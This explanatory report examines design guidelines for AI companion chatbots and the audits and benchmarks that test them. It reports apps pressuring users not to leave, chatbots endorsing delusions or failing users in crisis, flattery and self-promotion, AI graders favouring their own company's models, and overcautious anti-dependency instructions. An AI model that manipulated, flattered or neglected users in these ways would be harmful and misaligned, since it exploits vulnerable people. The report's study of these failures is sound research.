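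Governments can also act sooner without taking companions away from the people who have them. A rule that applies first to new accounts prevents new attachments to a doubtful design without breaking old ones, but it leaves existing users exposed if the design proves harmful. Users would still lose companions if governments never intervened, since 11 of the 30 disruptions had commercial causes. Any company that runs a companion may fail or change its plans, which is a reason to require a shutdown plan before users become attached.

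## Design guidelines that have been proposed and what supports them

About ten rules recur in published guidelines for conversational agents, including planning for a shutdown. Of these, truthfulness has the best experimental support. Most of the others rest on expert judgement, individual cases or trials that tested something slightly different, although several are easy enough to implement that this support is sufficient reason to adopt them.

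### Committees, experts and researchers

Researchers listed the hazards of dialogue systems before such systems worked well. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues warned about bias, privacy, safety and inputs that make a system misbehave. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Emily Dinan and colleagues described systems that produce abuse, agree with a user's harmful statements, or give unsafe advice in an emergency. Neither paper focused on users' attachment to chatbots.

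*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) sets out 13 recommendations and 10 design principles for chatbots. CNPEN, France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, wrote this opinion at the prime minister's request and adopted it unanimously more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The committee added 11 research questions because it had found few scientific studies to rely on. It expected that constant use of a "virtual friend" could create dependency, especially in children, but also that chatbots could help people who lack company or have been through a trauma.

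Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022) used a more formal method, the Delphi process, for *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*. Experts in a Delphi process answer a questionnaire separately, discuss their disagreements and then revise their answers. Answering separately first makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the rest.

The questionnaire used a checklist of 69 questions that a European Commission expert group had written for AI in general, such as whether a system tells users that it isn't human. Four experts rated how often each question applies and how much it matters, once for children and once for conversational agents, on three-point scales. Their answers matched 74% of the time before they met and 84% afterwards. Escobar-Planas and colleagues then combined the average ratings:

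risk = likelihood × impact

total risk = risk for children × risk for conversational agents

Human agency, which concerns users' control over their own decisions, scored 6.45 for children and 8.41 for conversational agents. Multiplied together, these give a total of 54.2 out of a possible 81. Privacy came next with 37.8, and effects on society and the environment scored only 7.8.

These numbers rank topics for a developer's attention, but they don't estimate how often children are harmed, because "likelihood" here means how often a checklist question applies. With only four experts, a different panel might have produced a different order, and the higher agreement after the meeting may show only that some experts yielded to the others. The paper also mentions that parents asked Amazon to change the wake word "Alexa" because other children were bullying their daughters of that name. An expert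 panel would probably have missed this harm, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a product after release, as the paper recommends.

For *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, researchers collected traits of the companions themselves from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and kept any that they found plausibly harmful. They examined four in detail and 14 more briefly. To decide whether a companion harms someone, they ask whether that person would be better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that comforts a man but also isolates him could therefore be harmful compared with a better design, even if having no companion would be worse. The researchers call their recommendations preliminary.

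In 2026 All Tech Is Human, an organisation for people working on responsible technology, published *AI Companions: Community Reflections and Multistakeholder Recommendations*. It drew on comments from more than 25 experts and on 108 responses to what it calls a non-scientific survey. About half the respondents worked in academia, the technology industry or civil society. Only 20% of respondents thought that AI companions could reduce loneliness. The trials justify more optimism than that, at least about the first hour after a conversation. The survey is a reasonable guide to what worries people in the field, but it can't show how companions affect their users.

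There is also a voluntary engineering standard on simulated empathy, IEEE 7014, published in 2024. These documents agree on a good deal, but their writers drew on many of the same incidents and studies, so the agreement is weaker support than it might seem. For example, All Tech Is Human and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cite the same survey of American teenagers.

### The providers' own rules

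OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, has hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and defaults that they can, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", meant to keep the assistant from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on it. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an OpenAI employee who described this section as "root-level". That puts it among the hard rules, so an adult can't switch it off by asking for a more possessive companion.

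Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic warns that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person, and this could affect its behaviour elsewhere. Instead, the company asks Claude to judge whether reliance is acceptable by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

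OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and acknowledges that training can fall short. It also notes that the Spec covers the model but not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models. The next section covers how far products follow such rules.

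### Ten rules compared

The ten rules differ in how much evidence supports them and in how much they take from users who are doing well.

| Rule | Reason for it | Main evidence | Cost to users who benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | Prevents deception | A small trial of an AI posing as human | Interrupts a story or a comforting talk |
| Limit simulated feeling | Reduces attachment, guilt and misplaced trust | A large randomised trial of warmth; users' accounts | Less enjoyable company |
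| Put no pressure on users to stay | Protects the freedom to leave | Mainly argument and product audits | Almost none |
| Support human relationships | A chatbot may take time from other people | Surveys and trials with mixed results | Nagging, or bad advice for people without safe company |
| Be truthful | Prevents false beliefs | Several randomised experiments | Less help with fiction and debate, if applied crudely |
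| Respond to crises | May prevent rare, severe harm | Individual cases; clinicians' judgement | A script when someone wants to talk |
| Protect minors | Children are still developing | Cases, surveys and expert judgement | Teenagers lose some help; adults may have to prove their age |
| Limit memory and data | Reduces exploitation and leaks | Experiments on disclosure | Having to explain a painful history again |
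| Plan for endings | Reduces grief when a companion goes | Reddit posts; one small experiment | An ending the user didn't want |
| Judge success by more than time spent | Removes a reason to foster dependence | Trials in which early appeal was a poor guide | More monitoring of private conversations |

#### Disclosure and simulated feeling

CNPEN wants chatbots to state their purpose in plain terms, for example at the start or end of a conversation. Disclosure matters most when someone would otherwise believe that they are talking to a person, as the volunteers did in the WhatsApp trial. It does much less to prevent attachment. Many Replika users become attached even though they know that they are talking to software. CNPEN noticed the same thing with "deadbots", which imitate a dead person's way of speaking. A bereaved user can feel that person's presence even after an explicit reminder that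 they are talking to a machine.

Disclosure may do more for children, who tend to see conversational agents as friends and trust them too much. Escobar-Planas and colleagues cite research in which clear information about a system helped reduce this excess trust.

Limits on simulated emotion address attachment more directly. Under CNPEN's proportionality test, a developer should detect or imitate emotions only as far as the product's purpose requires. The committee suggested that a "sad" chatbot could worsen one person's depression but relieve another's pain, and it didn't assume that imitation is always bad.

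*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companions not express vulnerability, fear or suffering unless the benefit is clear and outweighs the harm, as it might in a virtual pet meant to be looked after. If a user worries about leaving, the companion could reply, "I don't experience distress when offline." The paper quotes a Replika user who thought he had been negligent in creating a companion whose existence depended on him. He had not spoken to her for about a day because he couldn't face her without a plan for what would happen if he could never return.

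One man's post can't show how common such guilt is, but it illustrates the rule's purpose. The trial of five levels of warmth adds evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached users become. But it varied several relationship-seeking behaviours together, so it can't show which of them a rule should limit.

#### Leaving the chatbot and seeing other people

The rule against pressuring users to stay is the easiest to state precisely. All Tech Is Human lists phrases to avoid, including "I'm the only one who understands you" and "You don't need anyone else." Developers can search for such lines and remove them, and few users would miss them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders are less effective if the chatbot also asks an interesting question whenever the user starts to leave.

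Encouraging people to see others is harder to do well. The trial that compared a chatbot with a student peer suggests that human contact is worth encouraging, but it doesn't suggest that people seek contact because a chatbot recommends it. The strongest evidence for doing more than recommending contact is the experiment by Dunn and colleagues on rehearsing difficult conversations with AI. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends this kind of coaching, as well as companions that several people can talk to together.

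All Tech Is Human proposes requiring AI companions to encourage human contact periodically. For a woman whose husband reads her messages, "Have you talked to your family about this?" could be useless or dangerous. Someone whose friends have all died may hear such a prompt as a reproach. A suggestion tied to something the user has mentioned, such as a choir she used to enjoy, is likely to do less harm than a reminder sent on a schedule.

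#### Truthfulness

The persuasion experiments provide unusually direct support for a truthfulness rule, but they also revealed a loophole, since true statements can mislead people. Anthropic tries to close it by asking Claude not to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. Claude also should not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite.

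Honesty need not make a chatbot unkind. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have been done if that is false. It could say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared.

OpenAI makes truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, it also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. That promise addresses misuse by the provider, as in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, but it doesn't cover other companies that build products on OpenAI's models.

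Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere statements, not to statements that both sides understand as a performance. Without this exception for role-play, a chatbot couldn't voice a villain or argue the other side in a practice debate. The distinction is harder to apply to companion chatbots. If a persona tells a user, "I missed you all day," the provider may regard it as fiction while the user takes it as sincere. The exception requires both sides to know that it is a performance, so it no longer applies once the user has stopped treating it as one.

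#### Crisis response

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had worked with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun moving sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The case for these measures comes from deaths and clinical experience, because it would be unethical to run a trial that left a suicidal control group with a chatbot without such safeguards.

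Clinical experience doesn't settle every detail of crisis guidance. The Raine family's lawyers accuse OpenAI of weakening its guidance to keep users engaged. Futurism reports that in February 2025 OpenAI changed its Model Spec to treat suicide and self-harm as "risky situations" that call for extra care, rather than as off-limits topics. OpenAI kept an instruction that ChatGPT should never change or quit the conversation.

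The instruction to stay in the conversation would have served a provider that wanted longer sessions, but many people would also want this from a crisis counsellor, who doesn't hang up on a caller for mentioning suicide. The wording isn't enough to tell which motive was behind the instruction. Good crisis guidance would have a chatbot keep talking to the user while refusing to discuss suicide methods and helping them reach someone.

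Even a well-meant intervention has drawbacks. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that users disliked it when OpenAI moved their sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Someone who has just admitted to a frightening thought may take a sudden change of manner as rejection and not mention the thought again.

#### Protection of minors

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and avoid either condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Gülen (2025) notes in *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* that the change followed lawsuits over teenagers'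 deaths.

The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Its chief executive, quoted by OpenAI, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with the human contact they need to develop. He asked for more protection for younger users and for supervision by trusted adults. His comments are expert judgement about development in general, and trials of AI companions in minors are lacking.

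A rule for minors requires some way to identify them. OpenAI estimates users' ages and applies the teenage version when it is unsure. Adults can then verify their age. This is sensible if missing a child is worse than inconveniencing an adult, but some adults will have to prove their age to talk freely about their own lives. Protecting minors can therefore mean collecting more personal data, which conflicts with the next rule.

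#### Memory and data

All Tech Is Human wants providers to treat companion chats as high-risk intimate data, collect as little of it as possible and delete it soon. It also wants users to be able to refuse any secondary use of their data and still keep the service. The experiments described earlier on what people reveal to empathetic chatbots support these proposals.

CNPEN wants chatbots to save parts of conversations so that investigators can find out what happened when something goes wrong, but it acknowledges that this conflicts with data protection. The chat history is the central evidence in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Strict deletion would have protected the users' privacy but destroyed that evidence. One compromise would be to store recent conversations for a fixed period in a form that the provider can't use for training or advertising and can open only under a court order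 or at the user's request.

Limiting how a chatbot uses its memory can be less drastic than making it forget. Under Anthropic's instructions for Claude's memory feature, as quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Claude should never apply a memory that discourages honest feedback or constructive criticism. If a user had once asked for constant praise, the chatbot would still remember her job and her sister's name, but it would not flatter her.

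#### Endings

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companies publish a shutdown plan at launch. They could take out insurance to keep servers running for a time, or commit in advance to releasing the code or handing the service to a steward. Before becoming attached to a companion, users would learn that it might disappear, and those who are happy with theirs would lose nothing.

The paper also makes a much more speculative proposal, that some companions should end the relationship themselves. Its model is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but in later versions a well-kept one could find a partner and leave. CNPEN describes a Japanese robot that wore a 3D-printed mask of a dead relative's face and worked for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

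A fixed ending suits mourning because mourning customarily has one. Ordinary companionship has no customary end, and a company that programmed a contented widow's companion to leave her after a year would cause the grief that the rule is meant to prevent. Making planned departures standard would require better evidence that they help.

#### Measures of success

In 2021 CNPEN described how developers judged a dialogue by users' willingness to continue it and trained systems to increase that willingness. It pointed out that if people tend to answer insults, a system trained this way could learn to insult them. In the trials, users' ratings favoured early warmth and misleading arguments, which is a more ordinary reason for concern.

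OpenAI has committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. To act on this commitment, a company needs to measure something other than revenue or time spent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes one possible measure, a test of whether the model's answers break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. The test checks what the model writes, so it can't show whether users become dependent.

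*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests tracking signs of harm in users, such as social withdrawal, and publishing negative results. Tracking harm comes closer to measuring what matters, but it means analysing private conversations for signs of loneliness. It would be less intrusive to ask a random sample of users each month whether they are glad of the time they spent with the chatbot. People can misjudge how a chatbot affects them, so their answers would work best alongside other evidence.

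### Warmth for a lonely adult

These rules are hardest to reconcile when the warmth that comforts someone also makes them dependent. Suppose a retired man lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening. It remembers his late wife's name and asks about his knee. He sleeps better after these talks, but he has stopped going to a weekly card game because it clashes with them.

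The trial of warmth gives a rough idea of what is at stake across many users. People's mood was slightly better after talking to warm versions, and about one extra person in 23 showed early signs of dependence. Let *b* be the average benefit of warmth to one user and *d* the harm to one person who becomes dependent because of it. Among *N* users, warmth does more good than harm if

*N* × *b* > (*N* ÷ 23) × *d*, which means *d* < 23 × *b*

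Warmth would do net harm only if one case of dependence were at least 23 times as bad as the average user's benefit is good. That could easily be true if the benefit is a small lift in mood that fades within a month and the harm is the loss of a circle of friends. But the trial measured only early signs of dependence. If one in five people with those signs actually became dependent (an invented figure), the threshold would rise to 115 times.

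Lonely people may differ from the general population both in how much warmth helps them and in how likely it is to harm them. If warmth did them twice as much good at the same risk, the first threshold would double to 46 times the ordinary benefit. If it also doubled their risk, the threshold would return to 23. A provider that claims lonely people need warmth most therefore has to know whether warmth is also most likely to harm them.

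A provider can offer different settings to different users and adjust some parts of a chatbot's warmth without changing others. The retired man's comfort seems to come from the chatbot's patience, kindness and memory. It would probably comfort him almost as much if it stopped claiming to be lonely without him or promising never to leave. In the trial, the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one, which suggests that users would lose little if providers removed the most extreme behaviour. It is unknown whether the remaining warmth would still create as much attachment.

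Missing the card game is a better sign of trouble than the hour of conversation. Anthropic's test is whether he would, on reflection, endorse his reliance on the chatbot, and the simplest way to apply it is to ask him. The chatbot could mention that he used to enjoy Thursdays and offer to talk earlier or later that day. If he says he had grown tired of the card players, it should accept his answer. If he says he misses them but can't bring himself to go, it has a reason to help him return, perhaps by practising with him what to say after a long absence.

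Suppose a user says good night to a chatbot and plans to play cards with other people the next day. Replying "Please don't go yet" puts pressure on him to stay, while "Good night, enjoy the cards tomorrow" doesn't. "Tell me tomorrow how the cards went" is harder to judge, because it encourages him to see people but also sets up another conversation with the chatbot. A human friend would say it without a second thought, but the chatbot's company profits from that next conversation.

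The balance would change if the man had no card game and no one to call. One reader commenting on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* points out that a chatbot may be the only relationship from which an isolated user could build others. If the chatbot turned cold to prevent dependence, he would lose its help before he had anything to replace it. A provider would do better to keep the chatbot warm while it helped him find company, and to reconsider if he withdrew further.

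### Objections and replies

Critics complain that much of this is too vague to follow. A developer can't test whether a chatbot "respects dignity", and CNPEN gives no threshold for proportionality. Anthropic concedes that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than a rule, but argues that rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It still prefers clear rules where mistakes would be severe or where vagueness would encourage manipulation. OpenAI tries to reduce the vagueness by publishing pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers to difficult requests, and a set of tests based on the Spec.

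These replies work better for training a model than for holding a company to account. A page of reasoning about reliance can help train a model, but an outside auditor needs to be able to check whether something happened. Auditors would find "does not ask a user to stay after a goodbye" more useful than a paragraph about trusted friends. Parts of most of the ten rules can be made this concrete, although support for human relationships will always depend on the person.

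The charge of paternalism is strongest against rules that treat ordinary closeness as a warning sign. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* criticises instructions that Anthropic gave Claude in October 2025, which told it to prevent emotional attachment and to watch for signs of dependency, including harmless remarks such as "talking to you helps". The post argues that this would spoil many good conversations to prevent a problem that was rare with that model, and proposes a separate detection system that would leave other conversations alone. It gives no figures for how rare the problem was, but a remark that appears in most successful conversations is a poor warning sign whatever the rate.

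Defenders of the guidelines can answer that people can want to change what they want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. A companion that helps a user stick to a limit she has chosen isn't overruling her. This reply applies only to people who want to cut down, so it doesn't justify interfering with an adult who has thought about his companion and is content with it. Anthropic also lists moralising and condescension among the faults that Claude should avoid.

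The objection that companies use guidelines to avoid regulation is partly about timing. OpenAI's rules for teenagers arrived after the lawsuits, and JCOTS concluded that voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media. Providers also write and interpret their own rules, and can change them. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* makes a related complaint about *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's staff that promised more research and testing on emotional bonds with ChatGPT. It found the essay too detached and academic in tone for a problem that already affected users, and wanted systems for detecting dependency to be in place.

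OpenAI replies that a public document gives outsiders something stable to criticize and makes changes visible. The Raine case supports this, since the family's lawyers built part of their argument by comparing successive versions of the Model Spec. Outsiders can therefore use a published rule against the company that wrote it, but only if they learn that the company broke or weakened it. That is a reason to pair voluntary rules with outside audits and incident reports, both of which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests. A company that cites its guidelines to argue against legislation should be willing to accept those checks.

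## Whether products follow the guidelines and whether the rules work

A rule can fail because providers ignore it or because following it doesn't help users. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that popular companion apps often broke even simple rules, while the best general-purpose assistants did much better. There is very little evidence on whether reminders, break prompts, parental controls, age estimation or crisis referrals help users.

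### Replies to a goodbye

An auditor can check the rule against pressuring users to stay just by saying goodbye and reading the reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this 200 times on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting a reply as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or tempted the user with a reason to stay.

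| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, the wellbeing app from the trials described earlier. The share across all 1,200 goodbyes is 31%. Flourish's result suggests that a companion app doesn't have to discourage users from leaving. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, many of them created by users, so the company behind each app may not have intended the replies that discourage leaving, though it could still filter them out.

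The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics had smaller effects. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not because they expected to enjoy it. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

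Eighty extra seconds is a small harm, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone became dependent. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants may have been less eager to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

Users may not quit an app over its most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The "one more thing" line did not raise their ratings above those for a neutral farewell, but a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm raised the average from 46 to 74 out of 100. Competition might therefore remove the crudest lines and leave the one that keeps people longest. A list of banned phrases could also miss that line, because it sounds harmless.

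### Pressure from the rest of the app

For *Playing Games with My Heart*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin recorded themselves using the companion apps Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu in November 2025. At least two people annotated each app, and the annotators noted 276 instances of manipulative design in total. When the tester said they planned to delete the app, Nomi answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply."

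Much of the pressure was outside the chat. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page, so users collecting them saw the offer every day. Replika had a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did while the user was away. A test that covers only the chatbot's replies would miss both. The counts are a poor way to rank the apps because annotators had more to find in apps with more screens and sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

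### Benchmarks of chatbot replies

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives models the same 660 prompts and scores their responses for six kinds of manipulation, including flattery, attempts to retain the user and favouring the provider's own brand. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), roughly half of the test conversations across 14 models contained manipulation. The prompts were meant to provoke it and the models were old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this isn't the rate people encounter in ordinary use today.

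*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) examined companionship using 368 prompts based on Reddit posts in which people described attachments to chatbots. An AI grader labelled the replies of four models from mid-2025, and all four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. The researchers were most concerned that models set fewer boundaries when users seemed more vulnerable, though this varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 often resisted a human role when users spoke of love or friendship but set few boundaries with users in distress, while o3-mini set more.

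These scores depend partly on which guideline the benchmark's designers prefer. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Claude replied that it was "completely okay to not be okay right now". The researchers contrast this with another model's reply, which suggested seeing a professional. Anthropic's constitution, however, warns against automatically recommending professional help. A model can therefore score low on boundaries because it follows its provider's rule rather than the benchmark's.

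#### Warmth without substance

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai et al., 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in English and Chinese. The simulator, trained on real conversations, revealed private matters only when the model's replies earned it, and withdrew if the model judged, lectured or rushed the user.

In one example, a woman says she is terrified of her coming marriage. She stops talking about it after the warmest-sounding reply, which says the couple will be very happy, but says more after a reply that names her fear of handing over control of her life. The most common failure across models was offering warmth instead of real support. All three models tuned for role-play ranked in the bottom five in both languages, which counts against the assumption that a model built to play a character makes the best companion.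 The researchers did not test human counsellors or friends, so there is no human score for comparison.

### Simulated users in crisis

The most direct comparison of companion apps with assistants is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, from a Singapore government agency and FAR.AI. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on the public versions of six products. GPT-5.4 then marked each harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with a harmful belief or standing in for professional care.

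| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps referred users to crisis help far less often than the assistants did (5.4% compared with 82.9%). Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

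A model can also detect a user's distress but fail to act on it because of how the user explains it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of conversations with equal distress, one of which also involved a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was a god. The weaker models detected the distress about equally often in both conversations but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help in the one with the delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such difference.

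The same study tested some possible remedies. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made it safer in ordinary conversations, but the improvement disappeared when a delusion was present. Having it assess the delusion and draft guidance for its reply worked better but did not fully solve the problem. A rule that only requires a check for distress could therefore pass an ordinary test without protecting some of the users at greatest risk.

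#### Longer conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found that risk tends to build as a conversation goes on. They studied 810 conversations between nine models, mostly from 2025, and simulated users with conditions such as depression or mania. The simulated users were instructed to draw out a failure, so the results are closer to a worst case than to typical use.

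*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from the real chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A ten-minute audit from a new account would miss this increase.

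Newer models usually did better in this test, but not on every measure. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Part of any improvement over the original conversations, however, comes from the researchers having picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was far below the 86% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o.

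### How an AI grader can err

These benchmarks all use one model to grade another, since people could not read so many replies. In DelusionEval, the grader agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time. As an invented example, if a grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, a model that gives bad replies 10% of the time would score 26%, and one that gives them 30% of the time would score 38%. The second model gives bad replies three times as often, but its score is only about one and a half times as high. Such errors make good models look worse than they are and make differences between products look smaller.

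AI judges also favour models from their own company. Liu and colleagues found that this bias added 0.2 to 0.3 points to a model's score, while only 0.06 points separated the top three models in English. They used several judges and corrected for how strict each one was. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, when Anthropic's models played both the user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, where 1 is the best possible score. With an OpenAI model in both roles, it scored 1.9, which was still the lowest score of the models tested. Liao and colleagues used a single OpenAI judge to compare OpenAI's product with its rivals. Six experts reviewed the judge's definitions but did not check its verdicts on the conversations.

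Some judgements are easier to automate than others. Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated grader's ratings with people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.82 on safety, which included whether the chatbot directed the user to help, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on empathy. People also agreed poorly with each other about empathy. A regulator could therefore put some trust in an automated count of crisis referrals, but not in automated empathy scores.

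Reply length can also distort grading. Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies received more labels of every kind, so a model that writes longer replies can appear both clingier and more careful.

The large gaps are probably real despite these problems, because no plausible bias could explain the difference between Claude's 10% and Character.AI's 85%. A difference of a few points between two leading assistants is much less reliable.

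### Reminders and breaks

One of the most common proposals is that chatbots disclose that they are AI, and some versions would repeat the disclosure throughout a conversation. Media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo and her co-author argue that repeated reminders could backfire. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, she explains that people may confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. According to MSUToday (2026), confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the dependence it was meant to prevent. It could also sadden users who already regret that their companion isn't real.

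This argument rests on related research, not a trial of reminders, and some evidence counts against it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 people revealed more to a chatbot with a human introduction, which suggests that a clear AI label might reduce confiding. But one introduction in a short online session is very different from an hourly reminder to someone who has loved an AI companion for two years.

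No published trial seems to have compared AI companion users who are regularly reminded that they are talking to an AI with similar users who aren't. Until one does, the case for telling users once, clearly, is much stronger than the case for telling them every hour, because the first message can correct a mistake, while later ones mostly repeat what users already know.

No outcome study has tested break prompts on chatbot users either. In the trial described earlier, giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness only slightly, so a prompt that cuts a session by ten minutes would probably do less. Auditors should test break prompts together with the chatbot's replies to a goodbye, since a reply that urges the user to stay can cancel the prompt's effect.

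### Parental controls and age estimation

Parental controls also lack outcome studies. They may help families that already talk about the chatbot, but a teenager can open another account or move to an app without controls. An alert to a parent could save a life, but it could also expose a teenager whose distress is about that parent, so counting alerts would not show whether the system helps.

Age estimation should be judged first by how often it is wrong. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and that a system identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults (all invented figures). It would place 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teenage version, and leave 10,000 minors in the adult one. Two-thirds of the users it flagged would be minors. Wrongly flagging adults is tolerable if they can correct the mistake easily, but less so if they have to hand over an identity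 document.

No study appears to have compared teenagers' wellbeing or safety under the two versions. Without such a comparison, even perfect age estimation wouldn't show that the teenage version is better for them.

### The arithmetic of crisis detection

Detecting a crisis is harder than estimating age because far fewer people are in crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. At that rate, 1,500 of every million users would be at risk. A hypothetical detector might catch 95% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

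| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

The share of alerts that are right is

1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

or about one in eight. The detector makes few mistakes per person, but the people who are not at risk outnumber the others by more than 600 to one. For a service with 900 million weekly users, the same rates would produce about 9 million false alarms a week.

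Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If a response brings a benefit *b* to each person at risk and does harm *h* to each person flagged by mistake, it does more good than harm when

1,425 × *b* > 9,985 × *h*, which means *b* > 7 × *h*

A gentle message easily passes this test. The chatbot could ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide and offer a crisis line. A novelist researching a chapter would lose a few seconds, and the message might matter a great deal to someone in danger. But a person who gets the same script every night may stop mentioning how she feels.

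Calling the authorities is much harder to justify on the alert alone. It would send police or an ambulance to seven people who didn't need them for each one who might. An unexpected visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and it may harm the person at risk, which reduces *b*. If users learn that a sad conversation can lead to a police visit, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the detector will miss them.

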